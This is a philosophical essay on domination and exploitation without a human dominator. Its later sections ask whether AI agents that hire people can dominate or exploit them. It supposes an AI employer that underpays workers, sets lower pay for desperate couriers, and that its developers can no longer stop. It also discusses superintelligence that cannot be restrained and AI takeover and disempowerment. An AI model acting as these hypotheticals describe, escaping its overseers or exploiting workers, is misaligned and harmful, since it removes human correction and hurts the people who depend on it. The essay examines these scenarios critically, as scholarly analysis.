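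People who adapt to a master they don't have are a harder case for the facilitation view. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, reports that 238 American cities bid in 2017 to host Amazon's second headquarters, offering tax incentives, an exclusive airport lounge and renamed streets. Bryan credits Lillian Cicerchia, among others, with the argument that places competing for investment are in much the same position as workers competing for jobs. *Up Close and Personal* answers that such bids invite a relationship of domination, so anyone who opposes the relationship can also oppose the conditions that lead to it. This explains the winner's situation better than the losers'. A town that cuts its taxes for a company that then goes elsewhere has made a sacrifice to please a master it never had. Defenders of the facilitation view would have to say that the town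 lacked good options but was not under anyone's power.

The two sides would also disagree about workers whose bosses are fully accountable. Suppose courts and unions stop every employer from acting arbitrarily, but people without property still have to work for one of them. On the facilitation view, no domination remains, whereas on Gourevitch's view these workers still have masters, because other people, by defending property, leave them no way to avoid employment. The workers do lack an important freedom, but if no employer can treat them as he likes, "master" seems too strong a word for people who merely support the property laws.

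### Depending on other people's permission

Bryan thinks that Gourevitch is right about labour markets but that his test for domination is too narrow. Gourevitch asks whether workers have a reasonable alternative to selling their labour to an owner of productive property. Bryan makes this test more precise using G. A. Cohen's view that an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than what the person chooses and particularly bad in itself. Someone who would go hungry without a job paying three dollars an hour has no acceptable alternative to taking it.

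The political theorist Robert Taylor proposes that governments enforce strict competition policy and give people grants of capital, so that they can change jobs easily or start their own businesses. Bryan replies that business owners may still depend on others' permission to make a living. A self-employed app developer, for example, depends on Apple and Google, which set the terms for accepting apps into their stores and influence how prominently each app appears. For Bryan, structural domination consists in this dependence, and it can exist even between people who do not know of each other. Bryan therefore drops Pettit's requirement that dominators be aware of their power.

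This risks making domination too common, since almost everyone in a modern economy depends on other people's cooperation. Apple also needs developers, but it can do without any one of them, while a developer may not be able to do without Apple. Bryan's theory relies on such inequalities. Those who control most of the resources can decide who gets access and on what terms, without having to consider the interests of those who need them. So although Bryan's dominators need not interfere with anyone or know whom they affect, they are still a better-placed group, as Gourevitch's property owners are.

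### A ruling group without a plan

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis distinguishes the people who dominate from whoever upholds their position. He imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to get her out. If the man could just as easily have fallen in himself, his domination of her involves only the two of them. If instead a third person pushes only women into pits, the man can demand the same price, but his power is now part of a structure that the third person maintains.

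Vrousalis calls that person a regulator. A regulator can also be a social role or a norm that people have absorbed, and under capitalism the chief regulator is the state, which enforces property and contracts. Merely causing domination to continue does not make someone a regulator. Someone who trips over a wire and causes the death of a feminist leader may prolong male power, but the accident does not express support for it. The think-tank employee would be at most a regulator, which avoids the problem with Gourevitch's list of masters.

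Vrousalis denies that structures dominate. He argues that whatever makes domination possible need not be what dominates, just as a cathedral's roof may enable the walls to support one another without thereby having the walls' power.

He thinks a whole class can dominate without planning to. In his example, a prison holds 990 prisoners and has 10 guards. Prisoners can become guards by squeezing through gaps in the cells, but there are few gaps, so guards always make up about one per cent of the population. Nobody designed it this way. A workable alternative without a prison exists, but it would leave the guards worse off, so each has a selfish reason to enforce discipline. Together they have power over the prisoners, although they never intend to act together. Any one prisoner may become a guard, just as a worker may become an owner, but they cannot all become guards.

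Neo-republicans might reply that the guards are a latent team, since they can count on one another's support. Vrousalis says it must be common knowledge that each guard is able and willing to enforce discipline. Yet he also says that a guard could wrongly expect a colleague not to do her part, which is hard to reconcile with that common knowledge. If the guards could not count on one another, ten of them would struggle to control 990 prisoners. The example is good evidence that a ruling group needs no shared plan, but it does not show that the group can do without shared expectations. It also still includes a group that rules and a group that gains.

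### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke approaches structural domination through a different kind of case, in which a mugger points a gun at you in a park at dusk. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke finds that puzzling. If unused power is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone in the park he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. But if he dominates only the person he is threatening, domination no longer differs from interference. Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of his power, which limits the victims to people the mugger has seen, but Gädeke thinks this does not resolve the puzzle.

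Gädeke argues that whether the mugger dominates the women he has noticed depends on the society around the park. Suppose people there treat the mugging of women as normal, and muggers of women go unpunished. The mugger then dominates these women, because he could get away with mugging them even if other people turned up. Gädeke calls this *interpersonal domination*. It also involves what she calls *peripheral agents*, the many other people who sustain the norms by acting on them or accepting them.

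In a society that would arrest him, the mugger has only *opportunistic power*, which lasts until someone stops him. He may injure or kill people, but he does not dominate them in Gädeke's sense.

A woman in a sexist society can suffer *systemic domination* even if she lives and works only with other women, so that no particular man has power over her. The people around her still treat men as the authority on what counts as flirting and what counts as harassment, and will not take her seriously if she disagrees. Pettit would say she is at risk of domination. Gädeke answers that she already has a lower standing, whether or not any man ever gains power over her.

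Gädeke writes that "it is not the system as such that has power", and says the woman instead depends on the accumulated will of everyone who keeps the norms going. But people who repeat a custom do not have a joint will, any more than shoppers who together move a price. So she needs nobody's permission, and on Pettit's definition nobody dominates her. Gädeke's point about standing survives this objection, because a person can be ranked below others without needing anyone's permission. The remaining dispute is whether to call this domination or, as Kolodny does, inferiority.

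The claim that opportunistic power is never domination is harder to accept. A kidnapper who hides a captive for ten years controls her life more completely than any employer could. Gädeke suggests asking why the neighbours and the police failed to notice, since the reason may be that society did not protect people like the victim. But the reason may be only that the kidnapper was careful. Vrousalis's view more naturally implies that the kidnapper dominates her, because it allows that one person can dominate another without the support of a social structure. Gädeke worries that this would make racism and sexism look like ordinary crime. Distinguishing kinds of domination can avoid that problem without denying that the kidnapper dominates his captive.

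Gädeke's theory also requires a privileged group. A language is a system of norms that constrains all its speakers, but she does not usually count it as domination, because it does not normally empower some speakers while disempowering others.

### Institutions as dominators

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks that individuals as such never dominate anyone. One of his objections to the facilitation view is that it makes a slaveholder essentially the same as an armed robber. Both can force people to do as they say, and the law and custom that support the slaveholder become secondary.

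That difference is important, but the slaveholder may still be a dominator. Slave law let an owner decide whether to sell a slave's children, and two owners under the same law could decide differently. The law was so terrible partly because it gave such decisions to one person. If only the law dominates, it is hard to explain why a slave also has a complaint of domination against his owner. Hasan's theory does not count the master as a dominator, but it still recognizes a difference in rank, because he ties domination to unequal standing before laws, norms and customs.

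Fusco and Hickson, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, a separate paper with the same title, argue that people can be dominated both by agents and by structures such as economic imperatives and cultural expectations. They think protecting people from one another is not enough, because it leaves the source of their unfreedom in place. But they add that a structure dominates people only if it comes from outside them and they are typically aware of it as alien. On this view, sexist norms do not dominate a woman who has fully accepted them, although she may be worse off for having done so. Gädeke's theory does not exclude her, because its account of standing does not depend on whether she resents her position.

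### Market forces

In William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, domination is more impersonal. As the Stanford entry summarises it, a slave cannot act on his own judgement because he depends on his master's will, and market forces restrict people's judgement in a similar way. A producer must make what is most profitable, whatever she thinks is best to make, or lose out to those who do. She cannot effectively object either, since offering better or cheaper goods only adds to the competition. Business owners face the same pressure as everyone else, and Marx wrote that the laws of competition have "power over every individual capitalist".

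The political theorist Michael Thompson argues that when a factory owner moves production abroad in search of cheaper labour, the workers depend less on the owner's will than on the logic of the economy. *Up Close and Personal* replies that even an owner with no economic discretion could still harass his workers or interfere in their politics. Most owners also have some economic discretion, because they can usually accept lower profits without starving, while a worker who refuses every job may starve. The employer therefore still dominates his workers, and competition only makes his behaviour easier to predict.

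This is a good reply to Thompson, but it does not refute Roberts's Marx, since an employer could dominate his workers while the market dominated him. Some owners do have little choice, such as one whose workshop would go bankrupt if it paid fair wages. The more serious difficulty is that a market does not decide anything. Roberts's Marx treats both a master's power and the market's as power that people cannot contest, but the reasons are different. A slave can plead with his master, who may relent or refuse to listen, whereas no one person sets a price, so there may be nobody to plead with.

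### When nobody is better placed

Most theories of domination without a dominator still describe cases where some people rank above others. Considering cases without such a ranking shows how widely each theory applies.

Suppose ten potters sell equally good pots at the same market. Buyers go to whichever stall opens first, so the potters keep opening earlier to beat one another, until they all open at four in the morning. They sell as many pots as they did when they opened at eight, at the same prices. The buyers would have been just as happy to come at eight, but a potter who went back to the old hours would sell nothing. None of the potters has gained, and none has power or status that the others lack.

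The table compares how four theories would classify the potters, an ordinary mugging and the woman in a sexist society who has avoided every particular man's power.

| Case | Pettit | Gädeke | Hasan | Vrousalis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in a sexist society | at risk of domination | systemic domination | domination by institutions | structural domination |
| The victim of an ordinary mugger | domination | opportunistic power only | no domination | domination between two people |
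| The ten potters | no domination | no domination | no domination | no domination |

The potters could count as dominated only on the impersonal reading of Marx. They must keep up with the competition or lose their living, and none of them can change this alone. Marx was describing an economy divided into owners and workers, but this part of the argument would apply even without that division.

Even so, "domination" seems the wrong word for the potters' situation. They could solve the problem by agreeing to open at eight, and nobody would lose anything. If the town council forbade such agreements, the potters would have a complaint against the council. Without such an obstacle, they need a way of deciding together rather than protection from somebody. Their lost sleep is a real harm and a good reason for a rule about opening hours.

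As with the potters, no single agent sets the terms for the workers in version D of the test case, and the surplus enriches nobody, but in version D other people have better options. On Gourevitch's view, the workers' masters would be the people who defend the property laws that leave the workers with nothing better. On Gädeke's, their domination would depend on whether society gives people who live from small jobs a lower standing, for instance by ignoring their complaints. On the facilitation view, the workers would be dominated only if some agent could interfere with them at will. If version D drained everyone alike, only the impersonal reading of Marx would still apply.

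### When the dominator gains nothing

Vrousalis defines exploitation as using power over someone to extract a surplus from their labour. In one of his examples, a cook without property works for the owner of a cookshop. The owner sells the meals, pays the cook half of the money as wages and keeps the rest. She can do this because the cook has no other adequate way to get what he needs to live. She would still dominate him if she had this power but didn't use it, so there can be domination without exploitation.

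Suppose the cook works all day and every meal spoils before the owner can sell it. The owner's power over him is the same as if she had closed the shop and sent him home, but he has lost a day's labour. Calling both cases domination misses this difference. Vrousalis could capture it by dropping his requirement that an exploiter gain something and counting any use of dominating power to extract labour on unfair terms as exploitation.

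If no one gains from domination, it is also harder to explain why it lasts. Gourevitch notes that nineteenth-century employers profited from their power and used it in ways that preserved it. In Vrousalis's prison, the guards enforce discipline because they would be worse off without the prison. If they gained nothing from it, the prison's survival would need an explanation other than self-interest, such as habit, ideology or rules that no guard could change alone. The guards would still dominate the prisoners, but they would have less reason to oppose closing the prison.

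## Whether AI systems can dominate people

Philosophers who apply neo-republican ideas to AI disagree about whether software can be the kind of agent that dominates people. This is partly why some think handing decisions to machines would make people freer, while others think it could enslave them.

### Replacing officials with software

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that neo-republicans should welcome automated government, by which they mean any process that applies the law without an official's judgement, such as a camera that issues traffic tickets or an algorithm that decides on bail. Under ordinary government, somebody has to decide what the law requires in each case. Police, for example, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". This standard is so vague that even if citizens had an equal say in adopting it and could contest any search, the authorities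 would often defer to the officer. People in the street would still depend on what the officer chose to do. Where citizens have enough control over such discretion, Pettit accepts it and says that someone who dislikes a decision has just had "tough luck".

Sparks and Jayaram think automation would do better. An automated system has no will or intentions, so under the agency condition it cannot dominate anyone. It applies the same rules to everybody, so if it is transparent, people can predict how it will treat them. They also don't have to humour it, because its decisions don't depend on mood or on whether people have shown it respect.

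An obvious objection is that the system is a tool of whoever designed it. They reply that people would still gain something, because an official who writes a rule into a program decides once, in general terms, whereas an official with discretion can decide differently for each person. This is Lovett's point about published rules, and they admit that it would not satisfy Pettit. A bank's lending algorithm, for example, may simply carry out the bankers' will if customers cannot challenge its decisions. A public system would avoid this if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to considerations that everyone could accept.

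Theorists such as Gädeke raise a different objection. If people can suffer domination because laws and norms give them a lower standing, then removing the official's will does not remove the domination. Sparks and Jayaram concede that neo-republicans would then have no special reason to favour automation, but argue that it would still make people more equal. They say a program may apply a law unreasonably, but it cannot do so in bad faith, since it has no other ends to serve, and it cannot become anyone's social superior. They compare such a program to laws inherited from earlier generations, which Kolodny approves of partly because the dead cannot outrank the living. This reply is weaker than the one about tools, because a program that applied a caste law in good faith would leave the caste system intact.

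The case for automation is most convincing for simple systems. A traffic camera has no aims, and a driver gains nothing by being polite to it. The employer in the test case differs in both respects. It pursues a goal, decides about each worker separately, and could drop its own rules at any time, so it has the discretion that automation would otherwise remove.

Sparks and Jayaram themselves feel uneasy about a machine sentencing someone to prison, even justly. They suggest this is because people can blame or resent a judge, who is vulnerable to their resentment, whereas they can only criticise a program. A footnote makes an exception for "highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will", a prospect they considered remote. The footnote concerns blame, but the exception also affects their first argument for automation, because if software cannot dominate people when it has no will,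 software with something like a will might be able to.

### A master that means well

Sparrow (2023) considers an AI of that kind in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, hope to make it friendly, so that it would keep taking human interests into account. Sparrow answers that we would still be like pets, even if the AI treated us kindly.

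Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument, which in simplified form runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want to be free should not want a master.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be a master.
4. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first two premises express the neo-republican idea of freedom, so Sparrow mainly defends the third. A friendly AI might interfere only when this served people's interests, but so might a benevolent dictator. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this would be enough only if people could also stop the AI when it failed to convince them, as citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. He says power must be "hostage to reason". But people who worry about superintelligence expect that it could defeat any attempt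 to restrain it.

The designers of a superintelligence might instead guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and is unsure whether a system with it would still be an agent.

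This part of the argument is the least secure because Pettit makes an exception for disabling inner obstacles such as phobias. A man too afraid of heights to climb a ladder has no power over the person at the top. An AI designed to be incapable of cruelty would seem to be in the same position. People would still depend on whether its designers had understood their interests correctly, and Sparrow warns that a fixed idea of human interests could come to differ from people's own idea of them. If the designers could revise that idea whenever they liked, the designers would dominate people.

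Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but points out that the same argument would show that nobody should want God to exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. The comparison also bears on Sparrow's doubt about agency, since a perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent.

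Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could step in for the right reasons. Suppose that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their way of life. Luck thinks an AI that could stop them would be better than one that could never act against their interests. Parents similarly have power over their children, and removing it would deprive the children of more important things, such as good care.

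Luck's reply concerns how bad domination is, not whether it would occur. Some people would not want a God who could overrule them either, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds. The dominator Luck defends would interfere only when it was right to do so, and Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would meet this standard. The employer in the test case clearly doesn't, since it underpays people to advance its own goal.

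That employer does not need to be superintelligent. Sparrow's AI dominates everybody because nobody can restrain it. A much weaker program can dominate a few people if it controls their income and no court, union or supervisor actually restrains it. Unlike with Sparrow's AI, someone could introduce such a restraint at any time.

### The people behind the system

Most existing systems belong to a company that could overrule them, and several writers think the company is the real dominator. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) attributes power both to algorithms and to the companies that develop them. Hamilton imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case ring advertisements appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters a master to avoid punishment. Hamilton's political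 examples include Elon Musk's decision to comply when Turkey's leaders demanded that X censor some posts before an important election. The people affected had no authority over this decision.

The shopper is guarding against a predictable side effect, as he might take an umbrella in case of rain, whereas the users in Turkey depended on what an executive would decide. If the advertising company can change its system whenever it likes, the shopper also depends on the company's decisions, but this does not mean that the algorithm dominates him too. Hamilton considers his view compatible with that of Sparks and Jayaram, who accept that an algorithm may transmit its creators' will.

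*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) identifies the dominators more directly as the people who develop and deploy AI systems. People depend on these systems for healthcare and public benefits, among other things, and developers' and deployers' choices shape what the systems do. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) adds that explaining the systems would not remove this power, because a dictator could explain all his decisions and still do as he liked. Inviting the public to help with the design is not enough either if developers can ignore what they hear. Maas wants laws that give people "participation teeth", a way to force developers to take their views into account.

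This account fits a hospital's or a government's software well, but it fits version B less well. The people who developed that agent may no longer be able to stop or redirect it. If they cannot, they have no power over the workers, although they helped to cause the workers' situation and may deserve blame for it. On Pettit's view, they would dominate the workers only if they could still intervene and knew that they could. The same applies to a company that rents the agent its servers. If the company knows that it could shut down the business, it has power over the workers' jobs, even if it has no say in how the agent treats them each day.

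### Innovation without permission

Maas also finds a deeper cause in an economy where companies can release a new technology without asking anyone. Its opponents usually have to prove that it does harm, which is difficult when nobody yet knows its effects. This economy exposed teachers and scriptwriters, whose work ChatGPT disrupted although they did not belong to a marginalised group. Maas uses their case to answer the view that AI systems only worsen older forms of domination and that nothing about the problem is distinctively digital. A Dutch system for assessing childcare benefits might suggest that view, since it was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as a fraud risk.

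Maas concludes that potential innovators dominate everyone in a digital society. In Gädeke's terms, people suffer interpersonal domination when they are subject to a new system that the law does not yet regulate. At other times they suffer systemic domination, because the next such system could affect them. In *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* (2023), Hoeksema also asks republicans to pay more attention to the economic structures behind digital platforms.

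Maas's conclusion stretches Gädeke's idea too far. Teachers do not acquire a lower standing just because somebody may one day invent something. Pettit would say that it is merely possible *that* some inventor will gain power over them. If such possibilities counted, people would qualify as dominated as easily as they do in the coalition problem. Maas could still make the more modest claim that weak regulation makes it easy for companies to acquire unchecked power, which defenders of the facilitation view can accept.

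### How much agency a dominator needs

In Version B no company is in control, so whether the software can dominate people depends on whether it is itself the right kind of agent. Pettit's standard for agency, like List's, is mainly whether something pursues goals in light of how things are. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, working paper updated July 2026) treats this kind of agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can represent its surroundings, pursue goals, predict what its actions will achieve, choose between actions, plan, learn from the results, and do all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust has a little. Agents that write code or operate a computer have much more, and most AI agents now have components for reasoning, planning, memory and using tools.

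Chai and Railton note, however, that humans still mostly set the final goals of AI agents, and that the agents choose only intermediate goals and plans. Version B is therefore unusual more for the origin of its goal than for what the agent can do. But an agent may be able to dominate people while serving a goal that humans set. A human manager who serves the owners' goals can still bully the staff, because the owners leave the details to the manager. An AI agent told to keep a shop profitable could have the same latitude. Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop, has less latitude because Andon Labs formally employs the staff.

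Some definitions of agency are too easy to meet. Maas allows in a footnote that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because its state changes depending on whom it interacts with, but a vending machine also changes its state when someone puts in a coin. Maas still treats talk of technology dominating people as shorthand.

Even real goal pursuit may not be enough for domination. A wolf pursues goals, but a shepherd cannot reason with it. A master can listen to a slave's plea and grant or refuse it, so the slave has reason to plead, flatter and hold his tongue. The deference that neo-republicans object to makes sense only towards something that people can influence in this way, which suggests that a dominator must be able to respond to reasons.

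AI agents built on language models do this at least to some extent. If a courier writes that her child is ill and asks for the day off, such an agent can weigh her message against its delivery target and agree or dismiss her. Workers might learn which excuses it accepts and how apologetic to sound. The courier depends on its answer, and has just as much reason to choose her words carefully, even if, as a sceptic may say, the agent only processes words and does not understand them.

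A still stricter requirement is that a dominator must be answerable to blame. This seems too strict. A six-year-old king whose courtiers carried out his every order would be too young to blame, but his subjects would live at his mercy and have good reason to keep him happy. Current AI agents probably fail the requirement. Sparks and Jayaram think it is inappropriate to blame or resent an automated process, and Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion.

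As long as the courtiers obey, the child decides who goes to prison. The courtiers share responsibility, but being able to refuse does not make them the real masters. Payment services and online marketplaces likewise help to give the AI agent power by carrying out its instructions, but they do not make its decisions, just as prison wardens do not make a judge's. Even if the workers cannot sensibly blame the agent, they can complain to someone who could restrain it, as Pettit's recent account of complaints allows. The most plausible requirement for dominating people is therefore the ability to respond to reasons, which an AI agent can have without being the moral equal of the people it hires.

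### Applying four theories to the test case

The table is based on the assumption that software can be an agent if it pursues goals and responds to reasons. Each verdict extends a philosopher's theory to a case the philosopher did not discuss. Kolodny's column concerns inferiority rather than domination.

| Version | Pettit | Kolodny | Gädeke | Vrousalis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an owner collects the money | The agent dominates, because nobody checks its power to dismiss people. The owner does not, while unaware of having any power. | No inferiority yet, because software cannot be a superior and the owner neither uses nor welcomes the power. | Domination if society gives these workers a lower standing. Otherwise the agent has only opportunistic power. | The agent dominates, because the workers need its wages and have no adequate alternative. |
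| B: the agent keeps the money | The agent dominates, because it has the same power without an owner. | No inferiority, because no human being ranks above the workers. | The same as A, because the workers' standing does not depend on who owns the agent. | The agent dominates, because its power does not depend on a human profiting. |
| C: the agent also has a welfare | The agent dominates, but its welfare gives it no extra power. | No inferiority, because having a welfare does not make the agent human. | The same as A, because the agent's welfare does not change the workers' standing. | The agent dominates, for the same reason as in B. |
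| D: no single agent | No joint domination, because the systems have no common purpose. | No inferiority, unless there are human superiors behind the systems. | Systemic domination if norms give the workers a lower standing. | No domination, unless some group has power over the workers, as the guards have over the prisoners. |

Every verdict is the same in versions B and C. Whether the agent has a welfare may affect whether it gains anything, but it doesn't affect what the agent can do to people.

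Kolodny's verdict on version B is hard to accept on its own. Suppose the workers discover that their employer was a human pretending to be a program. Their pay, fear of dismissal and reasons for caution were the same throughout. Kolodny has to say that they had a superior after all, and so had a complaint they would not have had if the employer had been a program. He can reply that it is a further insult to learn that another person has been treating you as an inferior. That seems right, but it is a reason to recognise two wrongs, only one of which requires a human employer.

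On Gädeke's theory, whether the agent dominates the workers depends largely on how other people respond to them. If labour law excludes workers hired by the hour, and courts and neighbours do nothing when the agent cheats them, society backs the agent's power. If a court would promptly stop the agent once someone reported it, the agent is more like the mugger in the park. Even then, a worker who depends on the agent for months before anyone intervenes has much the same complaint as the kidnapper's captive.

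### Losing power without gaining a master

The workers in version D may lose nearly all influence over their working lives without coming under anyone's power. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how something similar could happen to humanity, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people taking part. As AI does more of the work, they depend on people less, and voting and consumer choice may lose much of their effect.

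People can lose power in this way without being dominated. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales reserves "domination" for cases where somebody has illegitimate power over other people. He calls it *incapacitation* when people lose the ability to build good lives, and *disenfranchisement* when humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and continue to run their own society, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy. Humans then have no say in most of what civilisation does, but they need not have a master if their weapons are powerful enough to deter the AI systems from interfering on Earth. People can also have a master while holding great power. Some Ottoman grand viziers helped to govern an empire, though they were legally the sultan's slaves and he could have them killed whenever he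 liked.

Bales also warns against assuming that people lose power whenever AI systems gain it. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily becomes subject to that power. But when a researcher becomes rich by curing cancer, both she and her patients can do more than before. AI systems could likewise become far more capable without putting anyone under their control.

Bales argues that AI systems would have most reason to seek control over people if they were strong enough to get it but still needed human labour or had something to fear from humans. The AI employer in the test case needs human labour because it cannot stand on a corner and hold a sign, and it pays for that labour instead of using force. Bales discusses a view on which power over people does not dominate them if it benefits them. On that view, an AI that hired people might not dominate them. He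 thinks it still would if it was not using its power in order to benefit them. The test case supports him, because a worker who is one dollar an hour better off has no less reason to fear dismissal.

Bales mentions the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals could each take a little and together leave people without what they need. Of the possibilities he raises, this is the closest to version D, but he does not pursue it. He compares the systems to locusts stripping an area of its plants. A swarm can ruin a farmer without having power over him as a landlord does, because it makes no decisions about him. In Bales's terms, version D is a clear case of incapacitation if the workers can no longer earn a decent living, and that can be as bad as having a master. But the workers have no master whose power could be restrained, so they need another source of income or different marketplace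 rules.

Disempowerment can still lead to domination. If a government no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes, and the citizens lose the means to remove it, its officials can treat them however they like. The same could happen on a smaller scale in version D. Suppose all the separate systems begin to rely on a single ranking of workers, so that anyone with a low rank cannot find work anywhere. If a company can adjust the ranking as it pleases, it dominates everyone on the list. If an AI agent does the ranking and nobody can overrule it, the agent dominates them. This could happen without anyone planning it, and the workers might find out only when one of them tried to appeal.

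## Whether an AI agent that serves no human can exploit people

An AI agent that can dominate its workers might still not exploit them, because most definitions of exploitation require somebody to gain. When writers on technology accuse algorithms of exploitation, they usually mean that companies use algorithms to exploit people. Those accusations may not apply to the same practices if no human profits from them.

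### Charges against today's algorithms

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss the use of AI to collect people's data and target them with advertisements, recommendations and other attempts to shape their behaviour. On their definition, one party to a seemingly voluntary agreement exploits the other when it "intentionally takes advantage" of a significant inequality in knowledge, power or resources. The exploiter offers terms that the other party accepts but would reject on a more equal footing. Google is far more powerful than any engineer it hires, but that inequality doesn't matter if the engineer has other good options.

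Benn and Lazar doubt that companies exploit individual internet users in this way. An art collector who buys a masterpiece for very little from an owner who doesn't know its worth exploits the owner. But one person's data is almost worthless by itself. Benn and Lazar suggest a closer comparison is a collector who buys the pieces of a priceless jigsaw puzzle from millions of people. Many pieces are duplicates, and assembling the puzzle takes a great deal of money and ingenuity. Each internet user gives up very little and gets free digital services in return.

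They find the charge more convincing when it concerns users as a group. Users together produce something extremely valuable but cannot bargain collectively, so technology companies get a disproportionate share of the resulting wealth, knowledge and power. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, companies held location data that could have helped governments understand how the virus spread, but governments could use it only on the companies' terms.

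Suppose an ownerless system collected the same data and used it for a goal nobody had chosen. The complaint about power would be as strong as before, since users would still have no say in what their data made possible. The complaint about wealth would be less clear, because no company would have the users' share. However, Benn and Lazar's definition of exploitation requires an intention to take advantage, whether or not the exploiter ends up better off, so a program that could form such an intention might meet the definition.

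Critics of gig-work companies say that these companies set drivers' pay by formulas the drivers cannot see, charge them high fees, and leave them to pay for their own cars and insurance. The companies gain, and so do passengers if fares are low. Online sellers can use personal data to estimate the most that each customer would pay. An AI employer could similarly estimate the least that each worker would accept, and offer three dollars an hour to a courier whose rent is overdue but five to one with savings. The first courier can complain that the employer used her overdue rent to lower her pay, even if she does not know who has the other two dollars.

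The data collection behind targeted advertising could leave either users or advertisers with a complaint, depending on who gains. The writer Tim Hwang argues that targeted advertisements seldom persuade anyone to buy anything. If he is right, advertisers are wasting their money and users are enjoying free services at the advertisers' expense. If he is wrong, the advertisements may move money from users to advertisers. Users lose little by handing over the data itself, so most of their complaint concerns what happens to it next. A courier, by contrast, has lost an hour of her life when she finishes the job, whatever the employer does with the result.

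### Human beneficiaries at a distance

One way to keep the benefit condition is to argue that version B of the test case does have a human beneficiary. The agent has no owner, but it must rent computers, pay fees and deal with suppliers and customers, and some of its money will reach people. However, nearly every payment in an economy reaches somebody, so there must be a limit to how remote a gain can be and still count.

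A reasonable limit is to count only gains that depend on the underpayment. An hour's work is worth ten dollars to the agent, and an equal split of the surplus would pay the worker six dollars instead of three. The table shows what four outsiders would receive for each hour of her work at each wage.

| Outsider | At three dollars an hour | At six dollars an hour | Gain from the underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
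| A computing company with a flat charge | $1.00 | $1.00 | none |
| A marketplace that takes 10 per cent of wages | $0.30 | $0.60 | none; it loses 30 cents |
| A lender who takes 20 per cent of what remains after wages | $1.40 | $0.80 | 60 cents |
| A customer to whom the agent passes on whatever it saves by underpaying | $3.00 | nothing | $3.00 |

The computing company and the marketplace do business with the agent, but neither gains from the unfairness. The customer may live on another continent and never have heard of the worker, yet receives exactly the three dollars the worker is short. Distance and the number of intermediate steps are therefore poor guides to whether a gain counts.

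Gaining from the underpayment doesn't make someone an exploiter, though. The customer is like the son who receives his father's savings as a surprise gift. A lender who studied the wage records and kept lending because the wages were so low would be more like another of Malmqvist and Szigeti's examples, a shop assistant who sells a gun to someone he realises is planning a murder. The shop assistant deserves blame for contributing to the killing, but he and the killer do not act together. A lender who planned the low wages with the agent would much more plausibly be a joint exploiter.

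Relying on such people raises a further problem. Suppose the agent passes its savings on to a customer on Monday but keeps them on Tuesday, while the same worker does the same job for the same pay. If exploitation requires a human to gain, the worker is exploited only on Monday. Malmqvist and Szigeti also mention clinical researchers who may exploit their research subjects to help future patients. If the drug being tested failed, no patient would gain, but the researchers would have treated the subjects no better. Finding a human beneficiary can show where the money went, but it seems a poor way to decide whether the worker was exploited.

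### Reaching a goal and being better off

Another answer is that the AI agent itself gains. On the subjective reading that Ehring distinguishes, this requires only that the worker's labour help satisfy one of the agent's actual goals or desires. Whether software has desires at all is controversial, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing programs probably do.

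Language agents combine a language model with a store of sentences about what the agent has observed, believes and wants. The agent feeds the relevant sentences to the model and asks it for a plan. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to have an internal state that represents it and leads one to pursue it, or to behave in ways that make sense as attempts to get it. The agent fits both descriptions. It may not have desires according to stricter theories, which also require a disposition to feel pleasure when one seems to have what one desires.

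If the agent in version B has desires in the less demanding sense, it benefits subjectively whenever an errand brings its goal closer. But it might pay people to hold signs that nobody reads. It would then have used up their afternoon and gained nothing, even subjectively, like the sweatshop owner whose goods proved worthless.

Some philosophers would set a higher standard. Those who think welfare consists in getting what one wants often exclude compulsions. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that if only genuine desires count, and genuine desires require a connection to conscious experience, then satisfying a non-conscious AI system's desires adds nothing to its welfare. Exploitation doesn't seem to need this restriction, even if welfare does. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. If a man in that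 state paid a desperate neighbour next to nothing to turn on radios all night, he would be exploiting the neighbour, however pointless the compulsion was.

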